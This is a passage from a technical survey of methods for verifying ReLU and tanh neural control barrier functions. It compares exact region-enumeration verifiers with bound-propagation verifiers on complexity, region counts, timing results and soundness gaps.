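An engineer can often settle the matter by examining the state. If b is exactly zero there, no neuron is at its switching point, and even the best allowed input makes b fall, then the barrier is invalid. When the inputs have limits, a violation on the edge of a region also proves the barrier invalid if the region contains a full piece of the boundary. The best achievable db/dt changes continuously, so it is also negative at nearby points inside the region. Adding a dimension test to SEEV would therefore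 turn its exact violations within regions into disproofs, even with a free input. The method of Ren and colleagues gives a disproof only for the controller it was run with.

Ren and colleagues' claim is therefore too broad as worded. Their advance is an exact condition for closed-loop systems that an optimiser can test directly. Once the flat regions have been removed, a negative value at a true boundary state shows that the barrier is invalid. The experiments do not show how much this improves on SEEV, because they compare the new program only with the 2023 one. In those runs, the 2023 program verified five of the 17 valid barriers, returned "unknown" for nine and ran out of memory on three.

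## How the cost of exact verification grows

The running time of an exact verifier depends mostly on the number of boundary regions and the time it spends on each one. Complexity theory shows that some networks are hard for every method, and geometric arguments give very large upper bounds on the number of regions. Trained barriers have far fewer regions than these bounds allow, but published running times still range from less than half a second to more than eight hours for networks with at most 1,024 neurons.

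### Some networks are hard for every method

One can turn a logic puzzle into a containment check. In the problem 3-SAT, the puzzle is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true. Let each logical variable be a state variable between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and build a network from two kinds of terms:

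- For the clause "p or q or not r", take max(0, r − p − q). When the variables are all 0 or 1, this term equals 1 if the clause is false (p = 0, q = 0, r = 1) and 0 otherwise.
- For each variable p, take p − max(0, 2p − 1). This term is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

Let b be the negative of the sum of these terms, and let the unsafe set be the cube where every state variable lies between 0 and 1. No term is negative in this cube, so b reaches zero only at a state where every term is zero. Such a state solves the puzzle. Containment therefore fails exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

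A polynomial-time containment check for all ReLU networks would thus solve every 3-SAT instance in polynomial time. Since 3-SAT is NP-complete, finding a violation is NP-hard, and no method can do it in polynomial time on every network unless P = NP. Proving that no violation exists is co-NP-hard, so it also can't be done in polynomial time on every network unless P = NP. We can't infer from either result how much slower than polynomial time a method must be.

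*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) proves a related result for ReLU Lyapunov functions, which certify that a system settles at an equilibrium. Verifying such a function is co-NP-complete, so the problem is hard, but every invalid function has a short disproof. For example, a Lyapunov function must be positive everywhere except at the equilibrium. If it is negative somewhere in a linear region, it is also negative at one of the region's vertices, because an affine function on a bounded polyhedron takes its lowest value at a vertex. Evaluating the function at that vertex is quick and proves it invalid. The system's dynamics can also make verification hard. *Hyperlyve* cites a proof that deciding stability is strongly NP-hard even for a simple class of nonlinear systems.

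The 3-SAT construction needs one state variable for every logical variable, so it implies little about an aircraft with three state variables. When there are few state variables, the network's number of linear regions is a better guide to how much computation exact verification needs.

### How many regions the boundary meets

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches at a hyperplane, which is a line if there are two state variables and a plane if there are three. When we add a hyperplane to those already in place, they cut it into pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. Counting the pieces is the same problem with one dimension fewer. Working down through the dimensions shows that M neurons and n state variables allow at most

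R(M, n) = C(M, 0) + C(M, 1) + … + C(M, n)

regions, where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the M neurons. For 1,024 neurons and two state variables, this is 1 + 1,024 + 523,776 = 524,801. With n fixed, the limit grows roughly like Mⁿ.

A barrier verifier needs only the regions that meet the boundary. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found 548 of them in a Darboux barrier with 1,024 neurons. For the aircraft with 128 neurons, the limit is 349,633 and they found 5,695. Most of the gap arises because the boundary has one dimension fewer than the state space. If it were a single flat sheet, the hyperplanes would cut it into at most R(M, n − 1) pieces, and the counts are close to that number:

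| System | State variables | Neurons | Limit on all regions | Pieces of a flat sheet | Boundary regions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 32 | 529 | 33 | 20 |
| Arch3 | 2 | 32 | 529 | 33 | 48 |
| Darboux | 2 | 1,024 | 524,801 | 1,025 | 548 |
| Aircraft | 3 | 32 | 5,489 | 529 | 436 |
| Complex | 3 | 32 | 5,489 | 529 | 168 |
| Aircraft | 3 | 128 | 349,633 | 8,257 | 5,695 |
| Linear4d | 4 | 32 | 41,449 | 5,489 | 1,204 |
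| Decay | 6 | 20 | 60,460 | 21,700 | 7,087 |

Ren and colleagues used four closed-loop systems. Arch3 and Decay are polynomial, Linear4d is linear, and Complex contains sines, exponentials and logarithms.

A real boundary can have more regions than the flat-sheet number, because it bends and can cross the same hyperplane twice. This presumably happens in Arch3. In the other rows, the count is between about a fifth and four fifths of the flat-sheet number. The count also grows with width roughly as the flat-sheet number does. In two dimensions, 32 times as many neurons gave 27 times as many boundary regions. In three dimensions, where the number of pieces grows like M², four times as many neurons gave 13 times as many regions.

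The limit on the number of regions for two hidden layers is the product of the limits for each layer, because the second layer's hyperplanes can cut each region of the first again. Two layers of 64 neurons in three dimensions allow up to 43,745² regions, or about 1.9 billion. Ren and colleagues cite a simpler limit for any network, 2 to the power of the number of neurons, which is 2¹²⁸ here, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. In the aircraft barrier of this size, Zhang and colleagues found 6,545 boundary regions.

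### The grid method in 2023

Zhang and colleagues timed their grid method on a PC with an Intel i7-12700 processor, 32 GB of memory and an RTX 3080 graphics card. They also ran the SMT solvers dReal and Z3 on most of the same barriers. These are some of the results, with times in seconds unless marked:

| System | Neurons by layer | Boundary regions | Enumeration | Checks | dReal | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
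| Darboux | 20 | 13 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.36 | > 3 h |
| Darboux | 64 | 47 | 1.89 | 0.13 | > 3 h | > 3 h |
| Darboux | 1,024 | 548 | 107.63 | 0.81 | > 3 h | > 3 h |
| Darboux | 10, 10 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 7.70 | 15.81 |
| Darboux | 512, 512 | 1,150 | 619.10 | 0.75 | > 3 h | > 3 h |
| Aircraft | 128 | 5,695 | 169.51 | 15.56 | > 6 h | > 6 h |
| Aircraft | 64, 64 | 6,545 | 11,730.28 | 18.22 | > 6 h | > 6 h |
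| Spacecraft | 32, 32, 32 | 207,405 | 12,108.11 | 1,798.08 | not usable | not usable |
| hi-ord8 | 8 | 98 | 3.70 | 0.02 | > 3 h | > 3 h |
| hi-ord8 | 16 | 37 | 35.05 | 0.00 | > 3 h | > 3 h |

dReal was slightly faster than the grid method on the smallest Darboux network, but neither SMT solver finished on any aircraft barrier. Neither could handle the spacecraft, because they need an explicit formula for the controller and the safety filter there does not have a simple one.

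**Width.** On Darboux, increasing the network from 32 to 1,024 neurons multiplied the number of boundary regions by 27 but the total time by about 400, from 0.27 to 108 seconds. A wider network has more regions, and each region takes longer to test because its linear program contains an inequality for every neuron.

**Depth.** The aircraft results allow a fairly clean comparison, because Zhang and colleagues tested the same total number of neurons in one layer and in two:

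| Total neurons | Regions, one layer | Time, one layer (s) | Regions, two layers | Time, two layers (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 436 | 7.35 | 467 | 21.39 |
| 64 | 1,645 | 21.05 | 1,324 | 273.37 |
| 96 | 3,943 | 65.22 | 3,754 | 3,207.34 |
| 128 | 5,695 | 185.07 | 6,545 | 11,748.50 |

Splitting the neurons into two layers hardly changed the number of boundary regions, but the largest run took 63 times as long. Nearly all the extra time went into enumeration, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that loose interval bounds are the cause. The slowdown therefore comes mostly from the search method, and a method without interval bounds could avoid it.

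Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of state variables matters most. Their appendix compares networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons on three systems. The Darboux barrier (two state variables) has 58 boundary regions and took 15 seconds to verify, the aircraft barrier (three) has 1,324 and took 273 seconds, and the spacecraft barrier (six) has 207,405 and took 13,906 seconds, or almost four hours. The main results list a third layer of 32 neurons for this spacecraft network but show ReLUs after only the first two layers, so the third may be purely linear.

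The two hi-ord8 networks do not fit this pattern. They have eight state variables, yet their boundaries meet only 98 regions in the network with 8 neurons and 37 in the one with 16. The smaller network cannot have more than 2⁸ = 256 regions in any dimension, but the limit for the larger one is 39,203. The program still took almost ten times as long on the larger network, because it has to eliminate candidate regions whether or not the boundary meets them.

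### Following the boundary in 2024

In the SEEV paper, Zhang and colleagues replaced the grid with a search that moves along the boundary from region to region. They used a workstation with an Intel i7-11700KF processor and the same model of graphics card. Some of their results, in seconds:

| System | Layers × neurons per layer | Boundary regions | SEEV | 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 × 256 | 15 | 2.5 | 315 |
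| Darboux | 2 × 512 | 15 | 3.3 | 631 |
| Aircraft | 4 × 16 | 136 | 0.65 | 36.7 |
| Aircraft | 1 × 128 | 5,778 | 20.6 | 207 |
| Spacecraft | 2 × 8 | 2,200 | 9.8 | 179 |
| Spacecraft | 4 × 8 | 4,918 | 60.1 | 298.7 |
| hi-ord8 | 2 × 8 | 73 | 0.54 | > 3 h |
| hi-ord8 | 4 × 16 | 3,984 | 22.4 | > 3 h |

dReal and Z3 again failed to finish within three hours on every system where they were usable.

The gain is largest on hi-ord8, where the older method has to cover an eight-dimensional space with cells. A grid with five cells per side has 25 cells in two dimensions and 390,625 in eight. In 2023, the older method took only 4 and 35 seconds on this system, but the networks had a single layer and the grid was presumably very coarse.

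SEEV's time depends much more directly on the number of boundary regions. On the five networks with more than 2,000 boundary regions, it took between 3 and 10 milliseconds per region, excluding the corner checks, and was slowest on the deeper spacecraft network. Doubling the number of neurons doubles the number of linear programs per region and makes each program larger, so depth still increases the time per region even without interval bounds. The corner checks took measurable time only on the spacecraft, where they accounted for about a quarter of the total.

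Zhang and colleagues do not state whether the older grid method ran on the same trained networks as the new one, so it is unclear how much of the speed-up comes from the algorithm. In 2023, they found 402 boundary regions in a Darboux barrier with two layers of 256 neurons and 1,150 in one with two layers of 512, and the grid method took 322 and 620 seconds. The SEEV paper reports almost the same times for the grid method, 315 and 631 seconds, but its own barriers of these sizes have only 15 boundary regions each. The grid method may have run on the earlier, more complicated barriers, or its time on these networks may have depended mostly on the grid and hardly at all on the number of regions.

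The aircraft barrier with 128 neurons gives a better estimate of the speedup. It has 5,778 boundary regions, and the 2023 barrier of the same size has 5,695, so the older method would have had a similar amount of work on either network. SEEV was about ten times as fast as the older method on this barrier. On the spacecraft, it was 18 times as fast for the shallower network and five times as fast for the deeper one. Those runs of the older method must have been new, because the 2023 paper contains no networks of these shapes with these times.

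### Larger closed-loop tests in 2025

Ren and colleagues ran their program on a virtual machine with 12 virtual processors, hosted by a PC with an Intel i9-12900K and 64 GB of memory. They compared it with the 2023 method on 24 barriers. These are some of the slower runs and two useful smaller ones:

| System | Neurons by layer | Boundary regions | Ren and colleagues (s) | 2023 method (s) | Result |
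|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 128 | 188 | 204.78 | 198.17 | invalid |
| Complex | 96, 96 | 15,558 | 19,686.48 | out of memory | valid |
| Linear4d | 24, 24 | 11,522 | 22,571.44 | out of memory | invalid |
| Decay | 8, 8 | 687 | 347.72 | 4,381.28 | valid |
| Decay | 20 | 7,087 | 19,842.22 | out of memory | valid |
| Decay | 12, 12 | 7,728 | 31,112.56 | out of memory | invalid |

The "Result" column gives the newer program's answer. Ren and colleagues describe their program as consistently faster, but it was slightly slower on the Arch3 barrier with 128 neurons. Its speed advantage also shrank as the networks grew. On Linear4d it was 27 times as fast with two layers of 8 neurons and four times as fast with two layers of 16. The older method ran out of memory on six of the 24 barriers, so on large networks the newer program's lower memory use may matter more than its speed.

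On Decay, enumeration time per region rose steeply, from about 0.07 seconds with two layers of 8 neurons to 0.6 seconds with two layers of 10 and 4 seconds with two layers of 12. Ren and colleagues report that enumeration time increases with the number of regions, but they do not explain why it increases so much faster than that number. SEEV needed less than 0.01 seconds per region on a six-dimensional spacecraft barrier with 4,918 regions. Ren and colleagues did not time SEEV, so it is unclear which program would be faster on the same network. Their condition requires fewer checks, but this saves little time if finding the regions takes most of it.

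Enumerating the regions took the most time in most runs. The Decay barrier with two layers of 8 neurons was an exception. It took 348 seconds in total, of which enumeration took 46, proving invariance took 184, almost all of it in dReal, and checking the starting and unsafe sets took 117. For a small network with nonlinear dynamics, the final proof can therefore take longer than the enumeration.

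The longest run took over eight and a half hours and showed that the network was not a valid barrier function. The program spent 31,100 seconds listing all 7,728 boundary regions and then 13 seconds on the optimisation that found a violation. Only a proof of validity requires the full list, so a program that checked each region as soon as it found it could have stopped earlier, perhaps much earlier.

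### Why times from different papers do not compare

The 2023 method's running time varied widely with the test conditions. For a network with 32 neurons in one layer and two state variables, it took 0.27 seconds on Darboux in its original paper and 24.10 seconds on Arch3 in the tests by Ren and colleagues, about 90 times as long. The boundaries have 20 and 48 regions respectively, which explains only a small part of the difference. The rest could come from the systems, the size of the state space, the grid settings or the computers.

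The programs also solve different problems. For the aircraft and the spacecraft, the 2023 method and SEEV consider every allowed input, while Ren and colleagues verify closed-loop systems. Ren and colleagues' times for valid nonlinear barriers include the time for a dReal proof, but the 2023 times do not. The two papers by Zhang and colleagues also define the spacecraft and hi-ord8 problems differently.

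### Faster enumeration in 2026

There appear to be no exact timings for ReLU barriers from 2026, but Yarbrough and colleagues report that their program for Lyapunov functions enumerates linear regions more than 150 times as fast as competing tools. It moves between regions by crossing facets instead of testing neurons one at a time. Each layer can subdivide the previous layer's regions independently, so many processors can work at once without sharing a queue. The program checks regions against the exact nonlinear dynamics as it finds them.

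A Lyapunov function has to decrease throughout the state space, so this program visits every region, not only those on a boundary. One of its examples has eight neurons and two state variables. Eight lines can divide the plane into as many as 37 regions, but this network has 16, the number that eight lines through a single point would give. Many of the lines in a Lyapunov network meet at the equilibrium, and the program handles such crossings without special treatment. A barrier verifier could probably use the same approach by keeping only the regions that intersect b = 0.

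A faster program helps less as the number of state variables, n, grows. Suppose that a barrier has one hidden layer of M neurons, that its number of boundary regions grows like Mⁿ⁻¹, and that the time per region stays constant. A program 150 times as fast could handle 150 times as many neurons in the same total time with two state variables, about 12 times as many with three, and only 2.7 times as many with six.

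## Verification by linear relaxation and bound propagation

An exact verifier checks linear regions one at a time, and a large network can have thousands of them at its boundary. Bound propagation checks many regions at once. It divides the state space into cells and computes, for each cell, ranges containing every value that b, its gradient and the velocity take there. If the barrier inequality holds even for the worst values in these ranges, the cell passes. Otherwise, the verifier splits the cell and checks each part.

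### Bounds on the output

Interval arithmetic gives the loosest ranges because it treats the neurons as independent. On the central cell of the diamond barrier b(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, where both coordinates lie between −0.4 and 0.4, it gives b ≥ −0.6. This bound allows max(0, x₁) and max(0, −x₁) to both be 0.4, which is impossible at any single state.

Straight lines keep track of such connections. Consider again the neuron whose weighted sum z lies between −1 and 2. Its mixed-integer encoding has a variable d that must be 0 or 1. If d may take any value in between, the inequalities a ≤ 2d and a ≤ z + 1 − d only require that

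a ≤ 2(z + 1)/3.

Together with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, this describes a triangle with vertices (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). This *triangle relaxation* contains the graph of the ReLU and also points that are not on the graph, such as an output of 2/3 at z = 0.

A linear program can use all three sides of the triangle, but solving one for every cell is slow. CROWN, a 2018 method that most verifiers of this kind build on, keeps one line above the ReLU and one below it. The upper line is the one just given, and the lower line is a ≥ λz for some λ between 0 and 1. To bound b from below, CROWN replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its lower line and each neuron with a negative weight by its upper line. It repeats this layer by layer until only the state variables remain. The resulting linear function reaches its minimum over a box at a vertex, and the signs of its coefficients determine which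 one.

For the diamond, the upper lines of the first two neurons are (x₁ + 0.4)/2 and (−x₁ + 0.4)/2, which add up to 0.4 for every x₁. The upper lines of the other two neurons also add up to 0.4, so b ≥ 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is the true minimum.

The three-neuron network from the first section shows what happens with a second layer. Let the cell be the square around its corner (1, 1) where both coordinates lie between 0.8 and 1.2. Neuron 1 is on, so r₁ = x₁ + x₂. Neuron 2 is undecided because x₁ − x₂ can be anything from −0.4 to 0.4, which gives 0 ≤ r₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 0.4)/2. Substituting these into the weighted sum of neuron 3 gives

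3 − r₁ − r₂ ≥ 2.8 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≥ 0.4.

Neuron 3 is therefore on throughout the cell, and b lies between −0.6 and 0.4. Since this range contains zero, the boundary may pass through the cell, so the program has to check the derivative there.

### Bounds on the gradient

An undecided ReLU has derivative 0 at some states in the cell and 1 at others, so the program lets the derivative be anything in [0, 1]. In the cell around (1, 1), only neuron 2 is undecided, and the gradient of b is

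−(1, 1) − d₂(1, −1), with d₂ between 0 and 1.

The gradient's components lie in [−2, −1] and [−1, 0]. The true gradients are (−1, −1) and (−2, 0), but these ranges also allow combinations that never occur, such as (−2, −1).

In a deeper network, the program starts with the output weights and works backwards. At each layer, it multiplies the current ranges by the derivative ranges and then by the weights.

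As splitting shrinks the cells, the range of a smooth activation's derivative shrinks to a point, whereas a ReLU's derivative keeps the full range [0, 1] in any cell that contains its switching point. For example, the derivative of tanh, a common smooth alternative to the ReLU, is 1 − tanh²(z). It ranges from 0.07 to 1 for z between −1 and 2, about as widely as the ReLU's, but only from 0.07 to 0.42 for z between 1 and 2.

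### Bounds on the dynamics and on products

To bound a nonlinear velocity, the program takes the velocity's first-order Taylor expansion at a point in the cell and adds a range that covers the error. For sin ψ, whose second derivative never exceeds 1 in absolute value, the error at a distance s from the expansion point is at most s²/2. Halving the cell's width in ψ therefore cuts the maximum error bound to a quarter.

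The Lie derivative multiplies the gradient by the velocity, and both are uncertain. *McCormick bounds* enclose a product of two uncertain numbers between linear expressions. If p lies between p₁ and p₂, and q between q₁ and q₂, then (p − p₁)(q − q₁) and (p₂ − p)(q₂ − q) are both at least zero. Multiplying out gives

pq ≥ p₁q + q₁p − p₁q₁ and pq ≥ p₂q + q₂p − p₂q₂.

Any weighted average of the two right-hand sides is also a valid lower bound.

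### One cell before and after a split

Keep the same network and cell, and let the state move according to

dx₁/dt = −x₁, dx₂/dt = x₁² − 0.4.

With intervals alone, the product of the gradient's first component and dx₁/dt is at least 0.8. The product of the second component and dx₂/dt is at least −1.04, because dx₂/dt can reach 1.04. The lower bound on the Lie derivative is therefore −0.24, and the cell fails verification. This bound combines a velocity from the left edge of the cell with one from the right edge.

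Linear bounds avoid some of that. Expanding x₁² around 1 gives 2x₁ − 1 plus an error between 0 and 0.04, so dx₂/dt lies between 2x₁ − 1.4 and 2x₁ − 1.36. With the gradient ranges inserted, the two McCormick inequalities bound the first product below by 2x₁ − 1.2 and x₁, and the second below by 1.36 − 2x₁ and −1.04.

Averaging each pair and adding the results gives 0.5x₁ − 0.44, which is −0.04 at the left edge, so the cell still fails. Choosing x₁ and 1.36 − 2x₁ instead gives 1.36 − x₁, which is at least 0.16, the true minimum. Here is the effect of cutting the cell in half at x₁ = 1:

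| Range of x₁ | Intervals | McCormick, averaged | McCormick, best choice | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 | −0.24 | −0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 to 1.2 | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

One split settles the cell with averaged bounds, but with intervals the right half must be split again. Neuron 2 remains undecided in both halves, so the improvement comes entirely from the narrower range of velocities.

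### A corner that splitting never settles

Sometimes the undecided neuron is the obstacle. Let b(x) = min(2x₁ − x₂, 2x₂ − x₁), so that D is a wedge with its tip at the origin, and let the state move into the wedge with velocity (1, 1). A ReLU network can write b as 2x₁ − x₂ − max(0, 3x₁ − 3x₂), whose gradient is (2 − 3d, 3d − 1). The Lie derivative is the sum of the gradient's two components, which is 1 for every d.

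Bounding each component separately places both between −1 and 2, which proves only that the Lie derivative is at least −2. The result is the same for every cell with the origin in its interior, however small. An exact verifier accepts this barrier after two checks. Bound propagation could accept it too if the program kept d symbolic until after the multiplication, because the two terms in d cancel.

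The method is therefore sound but incomplete, and for ReLU networks it stays incomplete even with unlimited splitting. Splitting brings it closer to completeness for a tanh network, because all the ranges shrink to points as the cells shrink. Any inequality that holds with a positive margin then passes once the cells are small enough.

### Four verifiers

In *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023) combined these bounds with *branch and bound*, which splits any box the bounds leave undecided. Their program starts with boxes 0.4 wide and stops splitting at a width of about 0.01. It treats b, the gradient and the velocity as three independent unknowns and takes the worst combination, as in the interval column above. It also requires the barrier inequality to hold throughout C, including at states outside D, which is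 more than is necessary for invariance.

The two proposed ways to bound the velocity are Taylor models and sampling. Only Taylor models guarantee the bound, since samples can miss the extreme values.

For an inverted pendulum with a 36-neuron tanh network, bound propagation took 16.2 seconds on average per verification. An SMT solver took 14.7 seconds per attempt but had accepted no network after 100 rounds of training and checking. Bound propagation also returned many more suspect states for further training, taking 0.004 seconds for each one compared with 1.34 seconds for the SMT solver. Wang and colleagues also trained a network with two layers of 256 neurons for a robot with four state variables, but they reported verification times only for the pendulum.

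Of the four groups, only Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation*, tested ReLU networks. The range of the ReLU derivative, [0, 1], does not depend on the state, so their gradient bounds are constants. Multiplying these constants by linear velocity bounds gives a piecewise-linear function of the state, which an off-the-shelf network verifier can bound. This method preserves more of the dependence between the terms than interval arithmetic does. They report a verified rate (the share of boundary cells that pass) 20% higher than that of earlier methods, in less total time.

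They check only invariance and assume containment, arguing that one can always shrink D by subtracting a constant from b. But this moves the boundary, so one would have to verify invariance again for the shifted function.

Vertovec and colleagues published their verifier in November 2025. It checks the inequality throughout D and bounds the gradient by linear functions of the state, again using McCormick bounds wherever two layers' derivatives multiply. The McCormick weights are fixed at one half, as in the averaged column above, although an optimiser could choose better ones. The cells are simplices (triangles in the plane, tetrahedra in three dimensions), and the verifier splits any undecided cell along its longest edge. A graphics card computes the bounds for many cells at once.

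All the networks in their experiments use tanh, and dReal is the only other verifier they compare with:

| Neurons by layer | Cells examined | Bound propagation (s) | dReal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 | 635 |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 | 1,820 |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.37 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 144.68 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 | no result |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,146.84 | no result |

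Every network passed completely. On the first network, bound propagation running on a 2016 graphics card was almost 400 times as fast as dReal. The last row is probably the cart-pole, the largest system tested, with four state variables. Its network is no bigger than the first one, but verifying it required about 2,000 times as many cells.

LightCROWN, released by Zhang and colleagues in May 2026, is also a verifier for smooth networks, and its experiments use only tanh. It replaces CROWN's linear bounds on the activation's derivative with the derivative's exact minimum and maximum over the range of z. For tanh, the derivative is largest at the point in that range nearest zero and smallest at the endpoint farthest from zero. This method does not tighten the bounds for a ReLU, because [0, 1] is already the tightest constant range for its derivative.

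The verified rates below are for the condition that b must not decrease anywhere in a boundary cell. "Adversarial" training exposes the network to worst-case disturbances of the state.

| System | State variables | Cells per dimension | Training | CROWN (%) | LightCROWN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 600 | ordinary | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 600 | adversarial | 99.2 | 99.3 |
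| Car | 3 | 50 | ordinary | 83.4 | 86.0 |
| Car | 3 | 50 | adversarial | 75.6 | 90.5 |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 6 | ordinary | 48.8 | 71.2 |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 6 | adversarial | 37.5 | 92.8 |

On the adversarially trained quadrotor network, LightCROWN was also faster, at 903 seconds against 1,503. But no rate in these comparisons reaches 100%, so none of these runs proved a barrier valid. Even one undecided cell leaves the barrier's validity undetermined. The algorithm labels such a result "UNSAFE", and the paper says the barrier violates the condition in that cell, but a failed bound does not show a violation.

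When the test also includes a term αb, LightCROWN sometimes verifies fewer cells than CROWN on the ordinarily trained networks, for example 47.9% against 50.5% for the car with α = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the way the bounds cluster near zero. But they also state that LightCROWN's gradient bounds are always at least as tight as CROWN's, and if everything else were equal, tighter bounds would verify every cell that looser ones do. The two programs must therefore differ in some other way. CROWN's linear bounds may, for example, preserve a dependence on the state that plain ranges discard.

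### Boundary cells that a grid can miss

A verifier that checks only boundary cells has to find all of them. LightCROWN evaluates b at the vertices of each cell and keeps the cell if b has opposite signs at two of them. This procedure, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to Hu and colleagues, can miss part of the boundary.

If we shrink the diamond to b(x) = 0.1 − |x₁| − |x₂| and use the earlier grid of 25 cells with sides of 0.8, the vertices nearest the origin are at (±0.4, ±0.4), where b is −0.7. Since b is negative at every vertex, the program keeps no cells to check and returns "SAFE" for any dynamics.

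The program can also miss part of the full-sized diamond. If a cell covers x₁ from −0.5 to 0.5 and x₂ from 0.9 to 1.9, b is negative at all four vertices, so the program discards the cell. That cell contains the top of the diamond at (0, 1), the state where the barrier fails in the earlier example.

Zhang et al. assume that b is approximately monotonic within a small enough cell, but the program does not test this. The assumption is hardest to defend for the quadrotor, where each cell spans a sixth of the range of every state variable. Computing bounds on b over the whole cell makes the assumption unnecessary, because the program then discards a cell only if the bounds prove that b has one sign there. Wang et al. and Vertovec et al. both use such bounds, as did the exact grid method of 2023.

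### Is it legitimate to differentiate a ReLU?

Ren and colleagues object that the method of Hu and colleagues, like the 2022 mixed-integer method, takes the derivative of a ReLU to be a step function. The theorem that derives invariance from the sign of db/dt requires b to be continuously differentiable, and assigning a value to the ReLU's derivative at the switching point does not make it so. This is a fair criticism of the written proof, and it applies equally to Vertovec and colleagues, who define a CBF as continuously differentiable but also provide bounds for ReLU networks.

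The results may still be right, because the computation does not rely on a single derivative value at the switching point. For example, the earlier barrier b(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x) wrongly passes at x = 0 when the state moves left at speed 1 and the ReLU derivative is a step function equal to 0 there. Bound propagation on a cell around zero allows each ReLU derivative to take any value in [0, 1], so the gradient lies between 0 and 2. The lower bound on the Lie derivative is then −2, and the cell fails.

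More generally, the ranges for a cell include the gradient of every linear region that intersects its interior. A cell that passes the check therefore meets the strict test from the section on invariance at every corner inside it. That test is sound, so using the range [0, 1] closes the gap in the proof for a fixed, locally Lipschitz velocity.

Checking whole cells also rejects the earlier candidate b(x) = x³. Its value decreases along trajectories on both sides of zero, so any cell around the boundary fails.

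The reply depends on using ranges that really contain all the gradients. An example from Hu and colleagues shows how a convention can enter. With the sign changed to the one used here, their barrier is

b(x) = 0.05 − max(0, √2x₁ + x₂) − max(0, √2x₁ − x₂),

on a box with x₁ between −0.1 and 0. They give the range of the gradient's first component as −√2 to 0. Both neurons are at their switching points at the origin, and counting both as on would give −2√2. The omission is harmless here because b is 0.05 at the origin, well away from the boundary, and the neighbouring box with positive x₁ would include the missing value.

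### One input for each cell or one for each gradient

When the controller can choose its input, the strict test requires a single input that works for every gradient at a corner. LightCROWN looks for one input that works for the entire cell, so its check would also be sound for ReLU networks if it treated every neuron that switches in the cell as undecided. Hu and colleagues give a formula for the best input at a state in terms of the gradient there. This works for a smooth network because each state has only one gradient, but a ReLU network has several gradients at a corner, and the best input may differ between them.

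At the top of the full-sized diamond, where the velocity is (u, 5), the gradient (−1, −1) requires u ≤ −5 and the gradient (1, −1) requires u ≥ 5. If u can range from −10 to 10, each condition can be met separately, but no single u meets both. A program that tested only these two gradients, each with its own input, would therefore accept a barrier that no controller can enforce.

The fault appears at gradients between these two, such as the midpoint (0, −1), which gives db/dt = −5 for every input. By the minimax theorem, if every gradient in a convex range has some allowed input that works at a given state, then a single input works for all of them. This requires a convex, closed and bounded set of inputs, which upper and lower limits provide. A program can therefore safely choose a separate input for each gradient, provided it tests the whole range and not only the gradients of the linear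 regions. The bounds of Hu and colleagues include the intermediate gradients, so their method is sound if it uses the full range when evaluating the chosen inputs.

The check can also pass a faulty state if a neuron switches exactly on the side of a cell. For example, the line x₁ = 0 can split the area around the diamond's top into two cells. Vertovec and colleagues count a ReLU as on if its lowest weighted sum in a cell is zero and as off if its highest is zero, so every neuron is decided in both halves. The right half passes with u = −10 and the left half with u = 10, although the faulty state (0, 1) belongs to both. Counting a neuron as undecided whenever its range touches zero prevents this. A trained network is unlikely to switch exactly along the side of a cell, and the problem does not affect tanh networks or fixed controllers.

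Vertovec and colleagues also write the contribution of the input incorrectly. Let s be the rate at which one unit of input changes b, and suppose that within a cell s is known only to lie between s₁ and s₂. With inputs between −1 and 1, the best input contributes |s|, so the guaranteed contribution is the largest of 0, s₁ and −s₂. The formula in the version prepared for their June 2026 conference paper uses only the lower bound and gives |s₁|. If the bounds are −0.5 and 0.5, the formula gives 0.5, although the input has no effect at a state where s = 0. It also overstates the guarantee in other cases with a negative lower bound. For example, it gives 2 instead of 1 when the bounds are −2 and −1.

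This could make the verifier accept an invalid barrier, but only for the two benchmarks with inputs, the cart-pole and a two-dimensional system. These are presumably the two rows without a dReal result. The mistake may be only in the printed formula and not in the program. Until someone checks the program, those two proofs are less certain than the other four.

### Cells compared with linear regions

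Exact methods check the network's linear regions, while bound propagation checks cells of the state space. The number of regions and the number of cells both grow exponentially with the number of state variables, n, but for different reasons.

For a network with n state variables as inputs and one hidden layer of M neurons, the number of boundary regions grows roughly like Mⁿ⁻¹. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the number of regions by about 2 with two state variables, 4 with three and 32 with six.

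The number of cells depends more on the margin by which the barrier satisfies its condition. Suppose db/dt is at least m along the boundary and the error of the bounds shrinks in proportion to cell width. The cell width must then be roughly proportional to m, so covering the boundary takes a number of cells proportional to (1/m)ⁿ⁻¹. Halving m increases the number of cells as much as doubling the network's width increases the number of regions. Taylor errors alone shrink faster than cell width, but a ReLU's gradient range may not shrink at all, as in the corner example.

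Using cells therefore becomes more advantageous as neurons are added. A larger network has looser bounds and takes longer per cell, but it doesn't necessarily need more cells. In the tests by Vertovec and colleagues, the network with 512 neurons needed 9,142 cells, while two of the networks with 128 neurons, tested on other systems, needed more. The 512-neuron network took about 16 milliseconds per cell, compared with 0.7 to 1.6 milliseconds for the networks with two layers of 64.

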